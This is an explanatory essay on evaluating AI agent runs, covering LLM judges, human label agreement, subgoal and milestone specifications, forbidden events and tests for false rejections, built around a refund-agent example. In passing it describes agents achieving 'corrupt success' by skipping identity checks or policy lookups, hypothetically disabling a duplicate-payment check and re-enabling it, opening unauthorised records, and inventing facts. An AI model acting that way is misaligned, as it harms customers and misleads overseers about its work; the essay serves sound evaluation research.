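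F1 scores make judges look more accurate than they are. If half the runs are valid, a judge that accepts every run has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 score of 67%. Several well-known models without tools scored below that, including GPT-5 at 61.0%. But Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1% without tools, more than GPT-5 mini scored with them, so tools don't fully make up for a weaker model.

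GPT-5 mini's score rose most on presentations, by 31 points, and least on databases, by less than two. A judge that opens a presentation can check whether a picture is in the right place, which a list of clicks may not show.

Restoring the final state doesn't expose a corrupt success, so the judge still has to look for a skipped policy lookup in the trajectory.

### The reference behind the human labels

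Evaluators usually measure a judge's accuracy by its agreement with human labels, but those labels depend on the annotators' views of which steps are valid. These views are still a reference, and because they are unwritten, they are harder to inspect than a reference file. If the annotators think the refund agent should look up the order before the policy, they will mark the reverse sequence as wrong. A judge that also rejects the reverse sequence will then score higher than one that accepts both.

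Defenders of human labels can reply that people don't need a full list of correct sequences to recognise a valid one. An experienced support manager can read the log of a refund task and tell whether the agent checked eligibility before paying, without having thought of that sequence in advance. If this is right, annotators working separately should usually agree even without a reference.

Annotators do agree fairly well on whether a run succeeded. For *AgentRewardBench*, a second annotator relabelled one agent's WebArena runs and gave the same verdict on success 89.3% of the time. This supports the reply, but judging success is mainly about judging the result. Two people can agree that the agent found the right product and disagree about whether it needed to open the other five.

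The evidence is more mixed for individual steps. Fan and colleagues report 89.1% agreement between annotators. But because people in pilot studies had disagreed about steps in complex tasks, they gave the annotators official solutions, along with labels suggested by three language models. The 89.1% figure therefore doesn't show how often annotators would agree without them.

Fan and colleagues partly tested this by having a separate group relabel 100 runs without the models' suggestions. The new labels matched the original ones on 84.06% of steps, so people evidently reach broadly similar judgements without the suggestions. The original labels also matched each model's suggestions only 67% to 72% of the time, so the annotators weren't simply copying. However, Fan and colleagues removed only the models' suggestions and don't mention removing the official solutions.

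Some of this agreement would occur by chance, because most steps are either clearly correct or part of an obvious failure. Fan and colleagues' original agreement corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of 0.77, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This implies that annotators who guessed at random with the same mix of labels would agree on about 53% of steps. If the mix was similar in the relabelled runs, their kappa was about 0.66.

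The best judge's 81.6% isn't far below the 84.06% agreement between the two groups of people, although the samples differ. Some of the judge's apparent errors may be cases where people would also disagree, and higher agreement with one set of labels could just mean that the judge has learned those annotators' habits.

Agreement also seems lower where more routes are reasonable. When two people independently checked some of the preferences in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, their kappa was 0.86 for safety refusals but 0.71 for complex planning. The original preferences came from a panel of language models, so without this human check the benchmark would only measure whether one model agrees with others.

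Some benchmarks get clear labels by removing difficult cases. Lù and colleagues began with 850 recordings that were supposed to be valid and excluded 327 because reviewers couldn't resolve their concerns about them. They kept all 850 invalid combinations. Apparently it was easier to confirm that a recording broke a known requirement than that it had no fault. They didn't measure agreement between independent annotators, so the benchmark provides little evidence on whether people can agree about disputed valid runs.

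Labels can also depend on what the annotator knows. In Pisupati and colleagues' study, only the annotators knew how each run ended. Hindsight can make sensible exploration look wasteful, as it does when a run is compared with an oracle path, so evaluators should decide whether they want runs judged with hindsight before collecting labels. The problem is greater for questions about efficiency. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) has annotators assess optimality, among other things, and they can't do that without some idea of a better run.

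Planting faults avoids human labels but brings back an explicit reference, the original trajectory. KC assumes that this trajectory is always correct and that every alteration makes it worse. One alteration deletes an intermediate step. If that step was an optional second check of the order, the shorter trajectory is still valid and may be better, but a judge that prefers it loses a point.

Mohammadi's labels are more reliable because the support desk has a written procedure, and a program confirms that every clean run follows it. Even with a written procedure, a check for the script's exact tool order would have rejected 27 of the 47 agent runs that passed the other rules.

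People can therefore label many runs without a complete reference sequence, but they need to agree on what the task requires. The evaluator can write down those requirements and give them to both the annotators and the judge. It would also be useful to test the judge on runs that complete the same task in several valid orders, with and without optional steps, and count how many it rejects. For the refund, the four ordering rules are enough to label each of these runs.

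## Replacing the full sequence with subgoals, rules and state checks

The four ordering rules for the refund describe what all 36 correct sequences have in common, without listing any of them. An evaluator can build a whole reference this way, specifying only what every valid trajectory must share and leaving the rest to the agent. The hard part is identifying which steps every valid trajectory shares.

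### A specification for the refund

An agent could follow the ordering rules and still refund the wrong amount, so a fuller specification also includes subgoals. A subgoal, or milestone, is an intermediate condition that a run should reach, whatever actions lead to it.

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| End state | One refund of the right amount to the right account, and no other change to the shop's records |
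| Subgoals | The agent has read this order, the refund policy and the payment method, and has sent the customer a confirmation with the right amount |
| Order | All three lookups come before any refund, and the confirmation comes after it |
| Forbidden events | A second payment, even if the agent reverses it; a message with the full card number; opening another customer's records |

All 36 valid sequences pass, because the specification leaves open the order of the lookups, the tool for finding the payment method, and whether and when the agent reopens the order. Even if the customer was entitled to the money, a run fails if it misses a subgoal by never reading the policy or breaks an ordering rule by reading it only after paying.

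The order rule has to cover every refund in the run. If it required only that some refund follow the policy lookup, an agent could issue a refund, read the policy and issue another refund, and the second one would satisfy the rule.

The specification does not penalize unnecessary actions. An agent can open the same order thirty times, or read all the customer's other orders, and still pass. To catch this waste, an evaluator has to add a budget or compare the number of steps with a minimum.

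### End states and partial credit

The loosest specification contains only the end state, but it still takes work to write. τ²-bench has 1,145 hand-written criteria for the 93 tasks that Sharma and colleagues used, or about 12 per task. *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) describes the original τ-bench as requiring one predetermined sequence of actions. That description doesn't fit τ²-bench, which mostly lets agents choose their own sequence of actions.

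*AgentBoard* (Ma, Zhang et al., 2024) uses subgoals to give failed runs partial credit on 1,013 tasks in nine environments. In one household task, the agent must put a clean egg in the microwave. The subgoals are to open the fridge, take the egg, clean it and put it in the microwave. A program searches the agent's observations for text showing that the agent has reached each subgoal. The progress rate is the highest share of subgoals reached so far, so opening the fridge raises it from 0 to 0.25.

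This distinguishes between agents that nearly always fail. Llama 2 13B completed 2.1% of the tasks and Mistral 7B 3.9%, but their progress rates were 18.9% and 24.6%. The progress rate also correlated above 0.95 with human ratings in each of the eight kinds of task. But the raters were four of the paper's authors, so they may have had the same subgoals in mind.

Ma and colleagues allow detours between subgoals, but each task has only one set of subgoals. When a task had several possible sets, they changed it to leave only one. In ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory, an agent could vaporize a liquid with a stove or a blast furnace, so they revised the instruction to require the stove. They made such edits to 40% of the ScienceWorld tasks, but to under 5% of all tasks.

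They say the edits don't make the tasks easier or harder, which is doubtful for some of them. One original instruction was to freeze orange juice. The new one specifies the room and the equipment, so the agent no longer has to work out what it needs. It also includes monitoring the temperature, and one subgoal is a thermometer reading. Orange juice can freeze without a thermometer reading, so that step is necessary only because the new instruction includes it.

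An evaluator using real requests can't rewrite them to suit the reference, so the specification has to include the alternatives. The refund specification does this by accepting the payment method from either system.

Searching for fixed text also works only where the environment describes events in predictable words. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) writes each subgoal as a "grading note" and has an LLM judge decide whether the agent achieved it. This avoids writing special test code for every set of tasks, but it makes the score depend on the judge.

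### Subgoals with forbidden events

*ToolSandbox* combines subgoals with forbidden events, which it calls minefields. In one of its 1,032 scenarios, the user wants to send a text message while the phone's cellular service is off. The run has four milestones:

1. The phone's settings show that cellular service is on.
2. The agent has searched the contacts with the right arguments.
3. The agent has called the messaging tool with the right arguments.
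4. The message database contains the right message to the right number.

The first two milestones can come in either order, but both must come before the third, and the third before the fourth. A program searches the run for the turns that best match the milestones in this partial order. It gives each match a similarity score between 0 and 1 and averages the scores. If the run contains a forbidden event, the final score is zero.

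If the refund task has five milestones, this method would give 0.8 both to a run that skips the policy lookup and to one that does it too late. An evaluator who considers the lookup mandatory would have to count only a full score as a pass. The matching also needs a condition against double payment. If the agent pays, reads the policy and pays again, the program can match the second payment to the refund milestone and give a full score.

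Forbidden events are useful when the right behaviour is to stop. Some scenarios withhold a tool that the agent needs, such as the one that gives the current time. An agent that still calculates a time difference must have invented the current time, so the calculation call is a minefield. But an agent can also avoid minefields by doing very little. On these impossible tasks, Mistral 7B averaged 76.8 out of 100 and GPT-4o averaged 42.0. On tasks requiring several tool calls, they scored 9.5 and 80.1. Lu and colleagues attribute Mistral's high score to its weakness at using tools. Evaluators should therefore report scores for the two kinds of task separately.

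*ToolSandbox* leaves efficiency out of its milestones and counts turns separately. Its tasks are short, averaging 3.8 tool calls, but Lu and colleagues still found that writing milestones took many iterations and deep knowledge of the tools.

### Subgoals for long computer tasks

*OSWorld-Pro* shows how much work the approach takes on longer tasks. It has 305 tasks on Linux desktops, such as preparing a spreadsheet, a report and a presentation for a quarterly review. DeepSeek-V4-Pro broke each task into subgoals, and people corrected the drafts, leaving 2,814 subgoals, an average of 9.2 per task.

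Annotators then labelled recorded agent runs, which averaged 55 steps. For each step, they noted which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible in the environment, whether the step made progress on it, and whether the step completed it. This produced 67,264 labels. Each task took an annotator between 5 and 20 hours.

The benchmark excludes tasks whose subgoals don't depend on one another in sequence, to avoid simple tasks made of unrelated parts. This also removes much of the difficulty of writing a reference, because the refund's three independent lookups would not qualify.

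Some independent subgoals seem to remain. In the quarterly review, the agent must insert a table of contents into the report (subgoal 6) and later add an agenda slide to the presentation (subgoal 9). Neither needs the other, so an agent could sensibly make most of the presentation first. But the labelling rules let a step target only the previous step's subgoal or the one directly after it. A judge applying this rule strictly couldn't credit the agent for jumping from the spreadsheet to the presentation. The rule makes labelling easier, but it can bring back the false rejections that subgoals are supposed to prevent.

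### Completion is easier to judge than progress

People can't spend up to 20 hours labelling every new run, so *OSWorld-Pro* uses an LLM judge. The table compares the best judge overall, GPT-5.6-Sol at its highest reasoning effort, with the annotators' labels. The human column shows how closely a reviewer who independently labelled the same run matched those labels. The scores are macro-F1, which for a yes-or-no question averages the F1 scores of the two answers, so the rarer answer counts as much as the common one.

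| Question about each step | Human reviewer | Best judge |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal does it target? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 |
| Does it make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 |

The developers suspect that progress and feasibility are more subjective. If an agent adds a feature to a program but also introduces a bug, people could disagree about whether that is progress. They could also disagree about feasibility, because a menu option may seem not to exist until somebody opens the right submenu.

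These cases are real, but they can explain only a small part of the gap. People agreed slightly less about progress and feasibility than about completion, but Cohen's kappa was still 0.87 for progress and 0.85 for feasibility. Two people labelling separately wouldn't agree so often if the questions were mostly matters of opinion.

A more likely explanation is that the annotators had definitions that the judge lacked. Under the annotators' guidelines, checking earlier work generally doesn't count as progress, and creating a substitute for a missing file usually doesn't make a subgoal feasible. The judge has to answer yes or no to each question, but its prompt doesn't explain either rule. Giving the judge the same guidelines would show how much of the gap is due to the missing definitions.

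The judge also errs toward calling subgoals feasible. People marked the subgoal as infeasible in 15.3% of cases, while GPT-5.6-Sol did so in 9.7% without reasoning and 5.1% at its highest effort. Its feasibility score fell from 67.5 to 61.9 with that increase in effort. More reasoning seems to have made the model more likely to judge that the subgoal could be reached.

Completion is therefore the safest of these labels for scoring, but small errors add up across a task's subgoals. The judge was right 94.1% of the time about whether a run eventually completed a given subgoal, compared with 95.6% for the reviewers. If its errors were independent, it would get all nine subgoals of a typical task right in only 58% of runs. The main score is the share of tasks in which the agent completes every feasible subgoal, and six models scored between 74.4% and 77.7%. With one run per task, those differences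 are too small to support a ranking.

Larger differences are informative even for progress. The judge found that 92.5% of Claude Opus 4.8's clicks made progress, compared with 39.0% of Minimax M3's. The recordings show Minimax M3 repeatedly missing the buttons it was trying to click.

### When a model decides what is necessary

*DynSTEER* tries to avoid the work of writing subgoals by having a model, Qwen3-Max, draft them before the run. The model uses the request, the available tools and the starting state to draft about six plans, each a graph of subgoals. A program discards graphs that use unavailable tools or contain circular ordering rules. It then builds a single graph from the subgoals and ordering rules that each appear in a majority of the remaining graphs.

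A majority vote finds the steps that are common in the model's plans, but these may not be necessary. If four of six plans reopen the order after the refund, the graph will require that step and reject a valid run that skips it.

The vote also handles alternatives badly, because each subgoal specifies a particular tool. Suppose four plans get the payment method from the order system and two get it from the customer's profile. The graph will then require the agent to use the order system. If the plans split three to three, neither lookup gets a majority, and the graph won't require the agent to find the payment method at all.

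The developers compared their graphs with the expert-written ones in *ToolSandbox*:

| Part of the graph | Share of drafted items that match the experts' | Share of the experts' items found |
|---|---|---|
| Tool operations | 84.0% | 81.9% |
| Forbidden events | 91.8% | 75.3% |

The 16% of drafted operations without a counterpart could cause false rejections, and the missing items could cause false acceptances. The graphs miss a quarter of the forbidden events, which is worrying because these events include irreversible actions.

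These figures don't show how many valid runs the graphs would reject. An unnecessary subgoal does no harm if every agent reaches it anyway, but if half the agents skip it, the graph could reject half the valid runs. Mistakes in the graph also do more harm when it controls the run. *DynSTEER* can stop an agent after 16 observations without a new subgoal, so it could cut off one that is succeeding by another route.

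### Rules from the agent's instructions

A rule's source is clearer if the rule comes from the instructions the agent received. Sharma and colleagues' AgentPex prompts GPT-5 mini to list only the checkable rules that those instructions state explicitly. For one airline run, this produced 68 rules about the agent's messages and 36 about the order or combination of actions. The model then checks the run against the list.

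Claude 3.5 Sonnet got full marks from τ²-bench in 58 runs, and AgentPex found at least one procedural violation in 48 of them, or 83%. This suggests that corrupt success is the normal case, but the number depends heavily on which rules count. These are some of the violations in the whole set of runs, including failures:

| Rule broken | Model | Violations | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't write to the customer and call a tool in the same message | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 449 | The customer may read a claim before the tool has confirmed it |
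| Check the records again after changing them | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | A silent failure goes unnoticed |
| Use the calculator tool for sums | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | The customer gets a wrong figure |
| Make one tool call at a time | GPT-4.1 | 7 | Dependent calls may run in the wrong order |
| Verify the customer's identity before changing the account | o4-mini | 7 | A stranger changes the account |

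Violations of the rule about messages make up 62% of the 723 violations in Claude's runs, but they usually harm nobody. The seven missing identity checks are far more serious, because an agent that skips them will sooner or later serve an impostor, even if every customer in the test was genuine. Breaking the calculator rule falls in between. In one run, the agent correctly worked out that $248 + $259 = $507 without the tool, but it might not get every sum right.

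Sharma and colleagues suggest that prompts should separate mandatory rules from advice. Until prompts do this, an evaluator can ask whoever owns the procedure whether breaking each rule would be enough on its own to reject a run. Only the rules for which the answer is yes belong in a specification of valid trajectories. The others can go into a separate report on style or good practice.

The extraction can also go wrong. In a manual check of ten extracted rules, nine fully matched the prompt, and the tenth omitted the condition under which it applied. For example, if the shop's procedure requires the agent to ask a manager before refunding more than $300, but the extracted rule leaves out the amount, the evaluator will reject every small refund that the agent correctly paid without asking.

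In the other direction, the extracted rules covered nine of ten passages sampled from the prompts, and the missing one concerned only formatting. These samples are small, and they can't reveal requirements that the company never wrote down, such as a ban on refunding the same purchase twice.

Experts can supply some of the missing rules. For *LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026), front-end engineers wrote procedures for turning design files into working web pages. They phrased the requirements as events that a judge can find in the record, such as creating the shared design settings file before the page components. On the same 92 runs, pairs of LLM judges agreed with each other more when they used the experts' criteria (average kappa 0.60) than when they used criteria written by a model (0.46).

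Higher agreement shows that the experts' criteria were easier to apply consistently. It doesn't show that every valid run satisfies them, since an engineer could create the shared settings later and still produce a good page. In *LH-Bench*, the agents receive the same procedure before they start, so grading them on it is fair. Grading an agent that never saw the procedure would only measure whether it works like these engineers.

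### Conditions on what the agent has seen

A subgoal such as "read the refund policy" may still be too loose. Suppose the shop changed its policy on 1 March, and the old policy still covers a customer who bought something in February. An agent that reads only the new policy meets the subgoal without reading the one that applies to this customer.

*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) sets requirements for the evidence an agent uses instead of the path it takes. The specification, called a contract, states which sources the agent must check, which it may not use, and what information was available at a given time. In one example, the question is whether an employee called Morgan could have known by 5 March that a client was likely to leave. A report from 12 March shows that the client was at risk, but an agent that answers "yes" based on that report has used evidence from after the date in the question.

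Flynt's main case is about claims that something doesn't exist. The agent had to find out whether a page had been created on an internal wiki. It answered that no such page existed, without opening the page that proved otherwise. Two LLM judges scored the answer 0.90 and 0.85, while *GroundEval* scored it 0.000.

The contrast is less impressive than it looks, because the judges saw only the question and the agent's written response and couldn't know what the agent had opened. The answer was also wrong, so checking it against an ordinary answer key would have exposed the failure. The agent's search scored 0.273 because it met some of the requirements, and the combined score was 0.191. The contract matters more when an agent gives the right answer after an inadequate search, which an answer key can't detect.

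A contract can also define evidence too narrowly. Another question was whether a human-resources employee could have known about a design discussion. Under the contract, the answer is no because the employee's role doesn't give access to meeting transcripts. But people can also learn about a discussion by attending it.

To save work, *GroundEval* drafts each contract from an observed run and has a person correct it. Flynt acknowledges that a source the agent never opened won't appear in the draft. If the observed refund agent didn't open the policy, the contract will omit it too unless the reviewer notices.

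### What happens between subgoals

Checking a few events leaves most of a long run unexamined. An agent could reach every subgoal of the refund and also issue a discount code to the customer's friend. The end-state condition in the refund specification would catch the discount code, but not a change the agent later reversed.

A milestone in *ToolSandbox* can close part of this gap by checking that a particular database has not changed since an earlier milestone. The refund specification could require that the shop's settings stay the same from the first lookup to the confirmation. Comparing the settings after every action would catch an agent that switches off the duplicate-payment check and later switches it back on, which the evaluator would miss if it compared them only at the lookup and the confirmation.

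To catch unauthorised reading, the evaluator needs a list of the records the agent may open and a log of everything it opened. A list of permitted actions catches more unforeseen misbehaviour than a list of forbidden ones, but it is more likely to rule out a harmless step that the list's author didn't think of.

Subgoals make it easier to see which parts of a task took unusually many steps, so an evaluator can look for waste there. In *OSWorld-Pro*, GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 4.9 steps per completed subgoal, and Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 9.9. These averages don't show how many of the steps were unnecessary, and one step may contain several actions.

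### Checking for false rejections

A specification needs to be tested on valid runs other than the ones that inspired it, because those will all pass. For *ToolSandbox*, one annotator wrote each scenario and its milestones, and another attempted the task with only the information an agent would have. The developers then tested the milestones against correct and incorrect runs by several models, in at least four rounds.

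An evaluator can collect further valid runs in several ways:

- have people do the task without seeing the specification
- take runs from different models, including some that use scripts where others click
- reorder independent steps, swap equivalent tools and add harmless retries, then execute the new sequences to confirm that they work
- review runs that pass the end-state check but fail the specification

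The person judging whether these runs are valid should use the user's request and the written procedure, because relying on the specification would reproduce its mistakes. When the specification rejects a valid run, the evaluator should find the requirement that caused the rejection and check whether the request, the procedure or a technical dependency supports it. If none does, the evaluator should remove the requirement or add the missing alternative.

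After such corrections, the evaluator needs to test the specification on new runs, since it now fits the old ones. If the specification accepts all of 59 new valid runs, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it rejects fewer than 5% of valid runs of that kind. A new model may work differently, so the test has to include that model's runs before the evaluator uses the specification to judge it.

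A specification that accepts everything would pass this test, so the evaluator should also break one requirement at a time in the valid runs. Removing the policy lookup from the 36 refund sequences leaves 12 different faulty sequences, all of which the specification must reject. It must also reject runs with a late lookup, a wrong amount or a second payment that the agent reverses.
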